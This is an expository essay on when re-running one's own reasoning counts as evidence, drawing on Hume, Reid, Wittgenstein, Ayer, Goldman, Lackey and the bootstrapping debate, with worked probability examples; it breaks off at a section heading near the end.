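# Double-checking one's own reasoning: when a second run is evidence and when it repeats the error

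## What a second run of the same reasoning can show

Double-checking a conclusion usually means producing it again: adding the column a second time, rereading the proof, or putting the same question to the same source. People do this with their own reasoning, engineers with instruments, and programmers with language models, which can answer one question dozens of times. How much a matching second result should raise confidence in the first depends mostly on the kind of mistake one is worried about. Repeating the steps will often catch a digit miscopied the first time, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong formula, because the second pass uses the same formula.

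The philosopher David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), described a mathematician who has just found a proof. However expert he is, he does not fully trust it at first. His confidence grows each time he runs over the proof, grows more when his friends approve it, and is greatest when the learned world applauds. Hume thought this growth was "nothing but the addition of new probabilities", and that it rested on past experience. He saw reason as a kind of cause that naturally produces truth but is sometimes obstructed by other causes, so anyone who reasons has to keep in mind a rough history of when reasoning succeeded and when it failed.

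Merchants, in the same passage, use a better check than rereading. They rely on the "artificial structure" of the accounts, which makes the total more trustworthy than the accountant's skill and experience alone could. Hume does not describe the structure, but he presumably means double-entry bookkeeping, in which the clerk enters every sum in two places and the two sides have to balance.

Hume did not explain why the friends' approval should count for more than another reading, or whether a tenth reading should add as much as the second.

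### Hume's regress of doubts

Suppose the mathematician judges that his proof is right. He then considers how reliable he is at proofs, remembers some past blunders, and lowers his confidence a little. But his estimate of his own reliability came from the same fallible mind. So he must ask how good he is at making such estimates, lower his confidence again, and go on like this without end. Each step takes something away, Hume argued, and nothing finite survives a subtraction repeated for ever, so a person who followed reason strictly would end up believing nothing. (He did not think anybody does. People judge as they breathe, because nature compels them to, and he took the argument to show that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning.)

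The argument's main error is to assume that every further judgement must lower confidence. Thomas Reid, in *Of Reasoning* (1785), compared the first judgement to the testimony of a credible witness and the second to an inquiry into the witness's character. If the inquiry clears the witness, his testimony is stronger than before, even though the inquiry was itself only probably right.

A modern version of the objection needs the notion of credence, which is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who would pay up to 30 cents, and no more, for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a credence of about 0.3 in rain. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, pointed out that a person who suspects a mistake in her reasoning does not yet know which way the mistake went. She may have been too confident, or not confident enough. They gave two worked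 cases:

- A reasoner starts with a credence of 0.9. On reflection she gives herself a 0.8 chance of having reasoned well, and thinks that if she reasoned badly her credence should have been 0.6. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the doubt lowers her confidence.
- Another reasoner starts at 0.8 and gives herself only a 0.7 chance of having reasoned well. But she thinks that any mistake she made was one of excessive caution, and that the right credence in that event would be 0.95. Now the average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.85. She has begun to doubt her reasoning and should be slightly *more* confident of its result.

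Hume's conclusion follows only if the suspected error is always overconfidence and the successive reductions add up to the whole of the original belief. Logic guarantees neither condition. Reid had already noticed that the second can fail, because an endless series of shrinking quantities can have a finite sum.

In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (2018), Peter Millican guesses that Hume went wrong by treating repeated checking like a message passed down a line of people, and suggests that Hume gave no argument for doing so. Such a message becomes less reliable with each person, just as a bet that pays only if every chosen horse wins becomes less likely to pay with each horse added. But when several witnesses each support the same claim, adding another usually makes the claim more probable, even if the new witness tells the truth only 51 per cent of the time.

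Millican's main complaint is that reason never obliged anyone to begin Hume's series of estimates. A person worried about a calculation normally does it again rather than estimating her skill at estimating her skill. Reid thought the same, and held that one "serious and cool" re-examination of the evidence should outweigh an infinite series of Hume's estimates. This seems right as a reply to Hume, but it doesn't measure the value of the re-examination itself. The comparison with witnesses is of limited help, because extra witnesses add weight only to the extent that they are independent. Millican notes that Ahmed, defending Hume in the related debate about testimony for miracles, stressed how hard it is to know whether witnesses are independent. A person's second look at her own proof is very far from independent of her first.

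### Slips and systematic errors

A *derivation* is the series of steps from given information to an answer. A *re-run* repeats a derivation with the same information, reasoner and method.

A *slip* is a chance error in one run that another run would probably not repeat. Someone adding up receipts types 74 for 47, and next time types it correctly. A *systematic error* is an error built into the method or the reasoner, so that every re-run tends to repeat it. Someone who believes that a price cut by 20 per cent and then raised by 20 per cent ends up where it started will get the same wrong total however many times he does the sum, and however carefully. (A $100 coat goes to $80 and then to $96.)

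The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result supports an answer. It is the probability of seeing that result if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. The same ratio applies to any claim. Suppose a dog barks on 90% of evenings with a visitor and 10% of evenings without one. A bark then has a likelihood ratio of nine in favour of a visitor. If the dog barked equally often without a visitor, the ratio would be one, and a bark would be no evidence. To update a credence, one converts it to odds (0.9 becomes 9 to 1) and multiplies by the ratio.

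*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about whether one has reasoned well, rather than about the question itself. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes a detective who concludes from fingerprints and witness statements that John is the murderer, then remembers that she has not slept for days. Her sleeplessness bears on whether she is in a fit state to judge, not on what John did.

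The standard case in the literature is a pilot short of oxygen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version close to a re-run. Aisha reads her gauges and maps, does the arithmetic and concludes, correctly, that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices her altitude. She knows that hypoxia impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed, and that pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time. If she redoes the sum and gets the same result, she learns nothing new about the fuel, since she is using the same readings. At most she learns something about her first calculation. A match is reassuring if hypoxia causes random errors, but not if it leads her to the same error each time.

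So a matching re-run is encouraging higher-order evidence too. Philosophers have written far more about the discouraging kind, although the encyclopedia notes that the two go together.

An *epistemic peer* is someone about as well informed and reliable on the question as oneself, such as a colleague with the same training who has read the same file, or a friend working out the same restaurant bill. If a peer gets a different answer, that is higher-order evidence that one's own reasoning may have gone wrong, while a peer's agreement is a reason for more confidence, as the approval of friends was for Hume's mathematician.

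### Two reasoners who are right nine times in ten

A small model illustrates the difference between the two kinds of error. A reasoner uses some method to answer a question. With probability *s* the method is faulty on this question and leads to one particular wrong answer; otherwise it leads to the right one. On each run she slips with probability *e* and gets one of *m* other wrong answers at random; otherwise she gets the method's answer. Slips in different runs are independent, but a fault in the method is present in every run.

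**Case A: slips only.** Let *s* = 0, *e* = 0.1 and *m* = 10. The method is perfect, and a single run gives the right answer with probability 0.9. She does the derivation twice and the answers match. There are two ways for that to happen:

- both runs are right: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- both runs slip and happen to land on the same wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.001

The probability that the shared answer is right is therefore 0.81 ÷ 0.811, or about 0.999. The second run cuts the chance of error from one in ten to about one in eight hundred. If the first answer was right, the second run matches it with probability 0.9. If the first was wrong, the second matches it with probability 0.01, because she would have to make another mistake and arrive at the same one of ten wrong answers. The likelihood ratio is 90, which raises the odds that the answer is right from 9 to 1 to 810 to 1.

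**Case B: slips and a possible fault in the method.** Now let *s* = 0.06, keep *m* = 10, and choose *e* so that a single run is exactly as accurate as before. That takes an *e* of about 0.043, because 0.94 × 0.957 is 0.90. Judged by single answers, the two reasoners are equally good. But in Case B more than half of the errors come from the method. A matching pair can arise in three ways:

- the method is sound and both runs follow it: 0.94 × 0.957² ≈ 0.862
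- the method is faulty and both runs follow it to the same wrong answer: 0.06 × 0.957² ≈ 0.055
- both runs slip to the same wrong answer: 0.043² ÷ 10 ≈ 0.0002

If the two runs agree, their answer is right with probability 0.862 ÷ 0.917, or about 0.94. The agreement removes less than half of the doubt. Its likelihood ratio is only about 1.7, because a wrong first answer has a 55 per cent chance of coming up again.

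A third matching run does almost nothing in Case B. The 0.94 is already a ceiling, and the general formula shows why. After *n* runs that all agree, the credence should be

(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 + *m* × [*e* ÷ (*m*(1 − *e*))]ⁿ)

The bracket is a small fraction, so it approaches zero as the power increases, leaving 1 − *s*. Repetition can remove the doubt that comes from slips, but it doesn't change *s*.

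In the model, a mismatch between runs has much the same effect in both cases. If the second answer differs from the first, at least one run must contain an error, and credence in the first answer falls from 0.90 to a little under one half (0.48 in Case A, 0.46 in Case B). Re-running is a real test in both cases because it could have revealed a problem. But the reasoner in Case B gets matching answers more often than the reasoner in Case A, 92 per cent of the time against 81, and each match is much weaker evidence that her answer is right, so consistent results do not by themselves show that a method is accurate.

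In practice nobody is handed the value of *s*. Suppose the reasoner thinks it equally likely that she is in Case A or in Case B. Her credence then behaves a little strangely:

| Runs, all agreeing | Case A | Case B | Unsure which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.967 |
| 3 | above 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.967 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.961 |
| 50 | above 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.943 |

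The second run helps a good deal, but further agreement after that very slowly lowers her confidence. Fifty runs without a slip would be surprising in Case A, where she slips one time in ten, and less surprising in Case B. So a long unbroken series is evidence for Case B, where her method might be faulty. The effect is small with these numbers, and it depends on her treating the two cases as the only possibilities. Still, it means that Hume's tenth reading may add nothing.

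This also explains why the friends' approval should count for more than another reading. If a friend uses a method that goes wrong on different questions and in different ways, the friend will reproduce the mathematician's wrong answer only by coincidence, about one time in a hundred, and the likelihood ratio rises back to about 90. But if the friend learned the subject from the same teacher and picked up the same bad habit, the two have *correlated errors*, meaning errors that occur together more often than they would if the runs were independent. The friend's approval is then worth little more than a re-run. Correlated errors could also weaken the evidence from what Hume calls the "universal assent" of the learned world.

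A person working alone can get some of this benefit by changing method. Millican advises someone who has solved a quadratic equation by the standard formula to check the formula's application, then put the solutions back into the original equation, then perhaps sketch the curve. Substituting the solutions back is a different derivation, so it would expose a misremembered formula, an error that reapplying the formula any number of times would miss.

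The model overstates what a re-run can show because it assumes that slips are independent from run to run. A person who remembers her first answer, or is still as tired as she was ten minutes ago, may well slip in the same place twice. Such an error belongs partly with *s*, even if the method itself is sound.

### How a mathematical answer can deserve less than certainty

It is odd to give a credence of 0.9 to the claim that the positive solution of a quadratic equation is 16, because the answer, unlike tomorrow's weather, doesn't depend on chance. Standard probability theory avoids this by assigning probability 1 to every logical truth, which amounts to assuming a reasoner who never fails to see what follows from what. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Talbott (2016) deals with reasoners who make mistakes, know that they make them, and use that knowledge to judge their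 own reliability.

In an example from Millican, you have solved a quadratic equation, a wrong answer will cost you $1,000, and somebody offers to insure you against error. Your past work, marked by a teacher, shows that you get such equations right 95 per cent of the time, so you should be willing to pay up to $50. Over a hundred such equations, you could expect to lose about $5,000 without insurance. The insurance has value even though mathematical truths could not be otherwise, because the process that produced your answer reaches the true solution only 95 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a similar general approach, in which people should treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability.

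Some epistemologists disagree, and hold that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel, whatever she ought to think about the state of her brain. If her readings logically entail that she has enough fuel, they still entail it after she notices her altitude, and it seems a basic rule of rationality to believe what one's evidence entails. But she would then be free to reason that the evidence shows there is enough fuel, that she concluded exactly this, and that the thin air therefore cannot have affected her. A pilot who had got the sum wrong could reason the same way and be just as convinced. The insurance case also supports the lower credence, which looks like the better guide for anyone who has to act on the answer.

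Reid made a different objection to Hume, that a reader's fallibility does not turn a demonstration into a probability. If the argument contains a false step, it was never a demonstration, and if it contains none, it is as good as ever. This is true of the proof, but Reid also agreed that people should keep their own fallibility in mind in every judgement, more in some cases than in others. A credence below 1 is a way to put a number on that fallibility.

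It is less clear whether this doubt should extend to even the simplest steps. Hume argued that it should, because a long addition can be shortened one figure at a time until it is a sum of two numbers, and probability never turns into certainty along the way. He also argued that if each single addition were certain, the total would be certain too, and nobody thinks that of a long column of figures. Reid thought that a person could admit to being fallible and still be certain that two and two make four, and Millican leaves room for self-evident judgements that involve no calculation and so no chance to miscalculate. The dispute matters little for longer reasoning, because tiny risks add up quickly. Someone who errs in one step out of a thousand will get a hundred-step calculation right only about nine times in ten.

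Both reasoners in the model are right 90% of the time, and Millican's insurance puts a price on their second runs. After one run, each should pay up to $100 to cover a $1,000 error. After two matching runs, the reasoner in Case A should pay up to about $1.20. The reasoner in Case B should pay up to about $60 whether she has done two matching runs or fifty.

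## Wittgenstein's second copy of the morning paper

In a discussion of memory in §265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a man who buys extra copies of his morning paper to make sure that its report is true. A reasoner who keeps repeating a faulty method is like this man.

Wittgenstein starts there with an imaginary table, something like a dictionary. A real dictionary can justify translating one word by another, and he asks whether an imaginary one could. The opponent thinks so, and calls the result a subjective justification. Wittgenstein objects that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". The opponent then gives the example of a man who is unsure whether he has remembered his train's departure time, so he calls to mind the page of the timetable. The opponent takes this to be checking one memory against another. Wittgenstein replies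 that it is a check only if there is some way to test the remembered page itself; otherwise the traveller is no better off than the man with the newspapers.

Two remarks later, Wittgenstein describes designing a bridge and testing its materials under load, all in his imagination. He would then have imagined justifying the bridge's dimensions, which is different from justifying them.

### The private language argument

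Wittgenstein wrote §265 as a step in what philosophers call the private language argument, not as advice on double-checking. A private language, in his sense, would have words for sensations that only the speaker could know about, so nobody else could understand it. A diary in secret code doesn't qualify, because somebody might break the code. His example is a person who has a certain sensation, decides to call it "S", and writes "S" in a calendar on every day that it returns. Each time he writes "S" again, he has only his impression that this is the same sensation as before, and nothing could show that impression to be mistaken. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and in that case it makes no sense to speak of getting it right.

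Wittgenstein intends §265 to rule out an apparent remedy, in which the diarist consults a mental table pairing "S" with the sensation before making each entry. Readers disagree about how the argument is supposed to work.

Many took Wittgenstein's worry to be that memory is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* quotes the philosopher Anthony Kenny's summary of the resulting debate. Critics said that unreliable memory is just as much of a problem for people who speak ordinary English. Defenders answered that people can correct their mistakes about public objects but not about private sensations. The critics then either denied that a claim has to be correctable to be true, or tried to show that private checks are possible.

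According to the encyclopedia, this whole exchange misses the point. A memory, accurate or not, has to be a memory *of* something that existed apart from it. The traveller's picture of the timetable meets that condition because it either matches a printed page or doesn't. The diarist's "memory" of the table is the only table there is, so when he consults it he is using the memory to confirm itself. Every reading of these passages is controversial, according to the encyclopedia, but this one explains why Wittgenstein answers "No" when his opponent suggests that the timetable and the imaginary dictionary are alike.

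On this reading, the newspaper comparison makes the diarist's position look slightly better than it is, because the newspaper reports events that either happened or did not, and the man could go and find out. The remark also allows ordinary checks of one memory by another, provided that there is something for both to be right or wrong about. As Frongia (1995) observed in *Wittgenstein and Memory*, philosophers have quoted §265 countless times but have much less often considered what it implies about memory itself.

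"Something independent" also need not mean another person. According to the encyclopedia, nothing in the argument excludes a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth and invents signs for his own use. He lives in a world that doesn't depend on his impressions of it. If he cuts a notch in a tree for every goat he catches and later misremembers the number, he can discover his mistake by counting the notches.

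In §270 Wittgenstein imagines the diarist finding that whenever he writes "S", a manometer (here, a blood pressure gauge) shows that his blood pressure has risen. His entries are now useful, and an outside reading can contradict them. But the reading tests his judgement about his blood pressure, and it no longer matters whether he has identified the inner sensation correctly each time.

### Ayer's objection

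The British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that a person's knowledge of the world must rest on their own experience, and he argued against Wittgenstein about this for most of his career. Yang (2001), in *Privacy, Individuation, and Recognition*, quotes Ayer's main objection, which uses the timetable.

Suppose the traveller looks up the page instead of picturing it. This helps only if he can trust his eyes and recognise the printed figures. If he distrusts his eyes, he can ask someone on the platform, but then he has to hear and understand the answer. Every check ends in what Ayer called an act of primary recognition, which nothing further checks. Ayer argued that unless the traveller simply recognises something at some point, the whole series of checks is worthless, however long it is. He concluded that Wittgenstein was wrong to treat checking one memory against another as a poor substitute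 for some better method. Ayer thought there was no better method, because people only ever have memory and present sensation to go on, and their checks differ only in how much cross-checking they involve.

Wittgenstein would have accepted part of this. On the first page of the *Investigations*, a shopkeeper fetches five red apples by looking up "red" on a colour chart and counting to five. When someone asks how the shopkeeper knows what to do with the word "five", Wittgenstein answers that explanations come to an end somewhere. Later he says that a person can use a word without a justification and still have the right to use it. But he would not describe the end of the series as an inner act of identification. People in pain say so without first identifying the pain by some test. And §265 requires only that whatever serves as a check could itself be tested, so a printed timetable qualifies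 even if nobody ever tests it.

Yang objects that Ayer assumes memory can work without any outside help, and that he writes as if every use of memory and the senses were equally trustworthy. A traveller with poor eyesight relies on his neighbour's eyes and his own ears. If his ears are bad as well, he can buy equipment and rely on the manufacturer. He never doubts everything at once, so he never needs a final act of recognition to support all the rest. Yang adds that people learn how good their judgements are mostly through action, by succeeding or failing. The traveller goes to the station, and the train is there or it has left. Ayer could answer that the traveller still has to *see* the empty platform, so this last point probably wouldn't have persuaded him.

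One can accept Ayer's premise and still deny that the methods are equally good for checking. Suppose the traveller remembers 8:15, and his memory for such times is right four times in five. He then pictures the timetable. Assume that the pictured page is certain to show 8:15 if that time is right. If it is wrong, the page will probably show it anyway, say nine times in ten, because the same muddled memory supplies both the time and the picture. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so his credence rises only from 0.80 to 0.82.

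When he looks at the real page, he could still misread it, and nothing checks his eyes. If the train actually leaves at 8:50, he might misread the time as exactly 8:15 one time in 200. If it leaves at 8:15, he might read the page correctly 99 times in 100. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 200, and his credence rises to nearly 0.999. Both checks end in an unchecked recognition, as Ayer said they must, but they differ greatly, even if only in degree, in how likely the second step is to repeat an error in the first.

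### Smudges and false reports

Wittgenstein's man can sometimes learn something from a second copy. Suppose his first copy reports that the local reservoir is 38 per cent full. The figure could be wrong because of a misprint in that copy alone, such as a badly inked 8 that looks like a 3, or because the reporter wrote down the wrong number. If bad inking spoils two such figures in a hundred and bad reporting spoils five, the chance that his figure is wrong is about 7 per cent. A second copy that clearly shows 38 almost rules out bad inking but doesn't check the reporter's number, so the chance of error falls to about 5 per cent.

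A lawyer who is suing the paper over the same article needs to know only what the paper printed, so a second copy cuts her chance of error from 2 per cent to almost nothing. Wittgenstein's man wants to know whether the report of the water level is true, and a second copy is a poor check on that.

In the terms of the previous section, the bad inking is a slip and the false report is a systematic error. But an error may be systematic for one kind of repetition and not for another. If the typesetter put 38 where the reporter had written 83, every copy of that edition will have the mistake, so the man won't find it by buying more copies. The evening edition might correct it. If the reporter's own number was wrong, another newspaper might have the right one, unless both papers took it from the same press release.

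### Goldman's worthless second witness

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman argued that a second opinion adds no evidence when its holder would have agreed with the first whatever it was. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree when she can't follow their arguments well enough to judge them. He doubted that the number of other experts on each side should, by itself, count for much, and gave the example of a guru whose followers adopt whatever he believes. A thousand such followers give an outsider no more reason to accept the guru's view than the guru did alone. Goldman also argued that hearing a rumour from a fourth person shouldn't make it more credible if all four picked it up uncritically from the same place.

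Suppose one person believes a claim, H. Goldman's condition for a worthless second believer is that, given the first person's belief, the second is just as likely to believe H whether H is true or false:

P(second believes H | first believes H, and H is true) = P(second believes H | first believes H, and H is false)

Goldman called someone who meets this condition a non-discriminating reflector of the first believer. The joint weight of the two beliefs is the likelihood ratio of the first belief multiplied by the left side of the equation divided by the right. When the two sides are equal, the multiplier is one, and the second belief adds no weight.

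For the slavish follower, both probabilities are 1. If a follower instead attends a random seven in ten of the guru's talks and believes everything he hears there, and nothing else on the subject, both probabilities are 0.7, and his agreement is still worthless as evidence. But a second believer who is even slightly more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false adds some evidence, however much he depends on the first.

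A re-run in which every error is systematic meets the condition exactly. Suppose the reasoner never slips, and her first run gives H. Her method will then give H again, whether H is true or false. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and her second run is related to her first as the follower is to the guru. For the reasoner in Case A of the previous section, whose only errors are slips, the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.01.

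A re-run can also meet the condition when slips are possible. If the reasoner has already made certain that the first run contained no slip, perhaps by checking it line by line, only the method can still be at fault. The second run may contain a slip, but that is equally likely whether the method is sound or faulty, so a match is still no evidence about H. Similarly, a reader who is sure that the figure in her newspaper is legible gains nothing from another copy.

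### Followers who choose their guru

Many philosophers think it obvious that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. Adam Elga has called a principle of this kind completely uncontroversial. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly opposes Elga on how people should respond to disagreement, but he too holds that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that the principle is wrong, at least for epistemic peers. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out her argument using a logic exam. A student who can't do one of the problems looks at the papers of three classmates, all equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other. But the student saw Chad copy from Beth, so it seems the count should be one against one.

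Lackey replies that this depends on how Chad copied. He may have worked through some of Beth's answer before accepting it, in which case two people have looked at her answer and only one at Anna's. Or he may never have looked at the problem but considered whether Beth was good at logic, which gives the student slightly more evidence for Beth's reliability than for Anna's. Lackey calls both kinds of copying autonomous and thinks they give Chad's opinion some weight of its own. She agrees that his answer adds nothing if he copied blindly, but her explanation is that someone who forms beliefs that way is too irrational to be Beth's peer.

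In *When Experts Disagree*, Coady (2006) argued that Goldman's treatment of dependent believers does not hold in general, and gave a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

Someone who copies an answer without looking at the question can still provide evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the student thinks Beth is equally likely to be a strong logician, who is right 95 per cent of the time, or a weak one, who is right 55 per cent of the time. Her answer then has a 0.75 chance of being right. Chad, who knows her better, copies her 90 per cent of the time if she is strong and 40 per cent of the time if she is weak. The chance that he copies a right answer is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.4, or about 0.54, and the chance that he copies at all is 0.65. When the student sees him copy, the probability that Beth's answer is right therefore rises to 0.54 ÷ 0.65,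 or about 0.83.

Chad is more likely to copy Beth's answer when it is right (about 0.72) than when it is wrong (0.45), so he doesn't meet the condition for a worthless witness, and this isn't a counterexample to Goldman's equation. Lackey's cases instead raise doubts about how many real followers meet that condition. Few people choose whom to believe without any regard for whether that person is any good, and the guru's followers may have had reasons for their choice too.

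Barnett still thinks some principle about dependence is needed, and his counterexample to Lackey resembles re-running the same reasoning many times. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. They are as rational and accurate as Dawn, so Lackey can't dismiss them as she dismissed the blind copier. Yet an outsider should be no more confident that the chicken is male than that it is female, because the millions have shown only what result the strut method gives for this chicken, which any one of them could have shown alone.

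The stipulation that nobody misapplies a method is essential, because if people sometimes got the strut method backwards, a second matching verdict would make the first a little more credible. Even then, as in Case B, no number of verdicts could raise the probability above the method's own 90 per cent.

Barnett proposes that one opinion depends completely on another if anyone who learns the second can predict the first with certainty. He counts opinions that are bound to agree in this way as one. Chad's answer depends completely on Beth's if he is sure to copy it, but not if he might have found a mistake and refused. Someone about to add up a column of numbers again can easily apply this test by asking whether there is any real chance of a different total.

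A useful re-run has to be able to disagree with the first answer, and has to be more likely to disagree when that answer is wrong. A checker who tosses a coin and approves the answer on heads passes the test, because his verdict is unpredictable, but his approval is worthless because the coin is no more likely to come up heads when the answer is right.

Lackey's point about double-checking applies fairly well to re-runs. A student who works the whole problem again, rather than just glancing at her answer, may catch a slip, as Chad might have caught one of Beth's. Lackey's point about choosing a source applies poorly, because Chad's trust in Beth is informative only insofar as he is a different person, who could have noticed that she is weak at logic. A student who repeats her own derivation seldom reconsiders whether the method suits the problem, and if she does, she relies on the same understanding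 that led her to choose it. She might have new evidence, such as an old exam on which a teacher marked the method wrong, but she could learn from that without doing the problem twice.

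## Testing a fuel gauge by its own readings

People sometimes repeat a method to find out whether the method itself is any good. The standard example of how this can go wrong comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who in 2000 described a driver named Roxanne. Her car has a fuel gauge that works well, but she has no reason to think that it works and no reason to think that it doesn't. She can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads her reasoning over ten days:

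- On Day One she sees that the gauge reads "full".
- She therefore believes that the tank is full.
- From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right that day.
- On Day Two the gauge reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full, and infers that the gauge was right again.
- After eight more days of this she believes that the gauge has a perfect record, and concludes that it is reliable.

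Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. Nearly all agree that it gives Roxanne no good reason to trust the gauge, since she would have compiled the same perfect record for a broken one. It is harder to say where she goes wrong, because each step looks acceptable by itself.

### Why Vogel aimed the case at reliabilism

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly leads to true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are both reliable, so her beliefs about the needle and the tank are justified. Deduction from justified beliefs and induction from a long record are also reliable processes, so a reliabilist seems bound to accept her conclusion.

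Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, notes that nobody in the literature holds the theory in so simple a form. Reliabilists usually add that the believer must not have evidence that undermines the belief. This doesn't help, because Roxanne only lacks evidence for the gauge's reliability and has none against it. The problem also arises without induction. Suppose Roxanne knows from the start that her gauge is either reliable or always wrong. If she may believe the first reading, she can deduce after one look that the gauge is reliable.

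Another defence is that bootstrapping is an unreliable process, since people could use it to approve any gauge, good or bad. Vogel rejected this defence, partly because almost any process counts as unreliable under some description. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, answers that reliabilists face this difficulty everywhere. A woman who recognises a maple tree through her office window is using her good eyesight, which is reliable, but she is also classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly. Reliabilists need a principled way to choose between such descriptions anyway, and Briesen thinks a good one would also count Roxanne's bootstrapping as unreliable. Vogel also objected that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer sceptics. Briesen replies that they need it only to show that their beliefs about the world are justified,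 and that the beliefs can be justified without anyone showing it.

This makes the defence possible but not very convincing. If 99 per cent of car gauges work, drivers who bootstrap will be right about their gauges 99 times in 100. Bootstrapping would then be a reliable process, but the ten days of readings would have contributed nothing to its reliability.

### Cohen's red table

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can justify a belief before the believer has reason to trust the source. Many philosophers hold such a view of eyesight. If a card looks red and nothing suggests a trick, they say, you may believe that it is red without first establishing that your eyes work. But then you could test your colour vision just by looking through a stack of cards. The first card looks red, so you conclude that it is red and that your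 eyes got it right, and you do the same for the rest.

In Cohen's best-known example, his son wants a red table. They find one that looks red, but the boy worries that it may be a white table with red lights shining on it. His father reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, and if it is red then it isn't a white table under red lights. The logic is valid, but the boy has learned nothing about the lights, because a white table under red lights would have looked the same and his father would have reasoned the same way.

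The table's red appearance should make the boy slightly more worried that it is a white table under a red lamp, so the father was wrong to use that appearance to rule the trick out. Suppose that one table in five in the shop is red, one in fifty is white under a red lamp, and the rest look some other colour. Before the boy looks at a table, the chance that it is a white one under a red lamp is 2 per cent. Once he sees that it looks red, only the red tables and the white ones under red lamps remain possible, and the chance rises to 2 in 22, or about 9 per cent.

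The father's argument is hard to block without giving up something else. Melchior argues in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* that the only options are the three in his title. The first is to accept that the father knows there is no trick. The second is to say that he knows the table is red but doesn't know that it isn't white under red lights. This denies *closure*, the principle that someone who knows one claim, and knows that a second follows from it, also knows the second. The third is to say that he doesn't know the table is red until he has some reason to trust his eyes. But most reasons for trusting one's eyes come from having used them, so this option could leave people with no knowledge of the world.

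### An investigation that cannot go against its conclusion

Titelbaum's diagnosis begins with the old idea that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have undermined it. In his example, a king of England hears a rumour that a visiting jester named Giacomo is a ladies' man, but knows that the source is unreliable. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests. If Giacomo is a ladies' man, the stories must be true, and if he isn't, he must invent convincing ones. Giacomo will obey, because disobedience carries the death penalty and Italian nobles at court know the truth about him. The rumour is in fact correct, and every story he tells that evening is true. Titelbaum thinks it absurd that the king could now be justified in believing the rumour, since he ordered the evidence for it himself.

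He calls this a no-lose investigation, and defines it by three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows in advance that by a certain later time she will not have gained any justification for denying it.
3. She also knows in advance that if the claim is true, she will be justified in believing it by that time.

On the theories that Vogel and Cohen criticised, Roxanne can meet all three if she understands the theory and can foresee how she will reason. In Titelbaum's version, her brother drives the car or adds some fuel each day before she looks, so the sequence of readings gives no clue about whether the gauge is reliable. Without the brother, the readings might have counted against the gauge. If the needle had climbed all week while she drove to work without refuelling, that would have suggested the gauge was faulty.

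The definition depends on what the investigator knows, which keeps it from ruling out some good investigations. Someone who drills directly above an oil field is sure to strike oil, but as far as he knows the well may be dry, so he is running a real test. Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which people come to believe they are conscious could never produce the opposite belief, yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that this case does not meet the first condition, because nobody starts out without justification for believing she is conscious and then acquires it.

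Under reliabilism, Roxanne's investigation cannot count against the gauge, because if the gauge were broken, her beliefs about the tank would be unjustified without her noticing. If she could notice, that would be evidence that the gauge was broken, and her ten-day investigation could count against it. Titelbaum proves that theories on which people can always tell when they lack justification rule out no-lose investigations, given closure and a principle linking present to future justification. Theories that deny closure can also avoid them. So does Crispin Wright's theory, on which people are entitled to trust basic faculties such as perception from the start and therefore never have to earn that trust by using them.

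Titelbaum presents this as one fault of bootstrapping and allows that there may be others. It is mainly a fault in theories of justification. An ordinary driver who never thinks ahead doesn't meet the second and third conditions, but her reasoning is no better than that of a Roxanne who has studied epistemology. The likelihood ratio is one for both drivers, because each was certain to record ten matches whether the gauge worked or not, so neither record is evidence that the gauge works.

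A test that can give a bad result may still not be worth trusting. Barnett describes an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor named Raymond meets an islander and asks, "Are you a knight?" Half the fools would say no, but all the knights and knaves would say yes. If the three kinds were equally likely beforehand, a yes leaves a 40 per cent chance that the man is a knight, 40 per cent that he is a knave and 20 per cent that he is a fool. Raymond now knows the man is less likely to be a fool, but the islander's next answer on an unrelated matter is still as likely to be wrong as right.

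### Barnett's view that the fault lies in the first step

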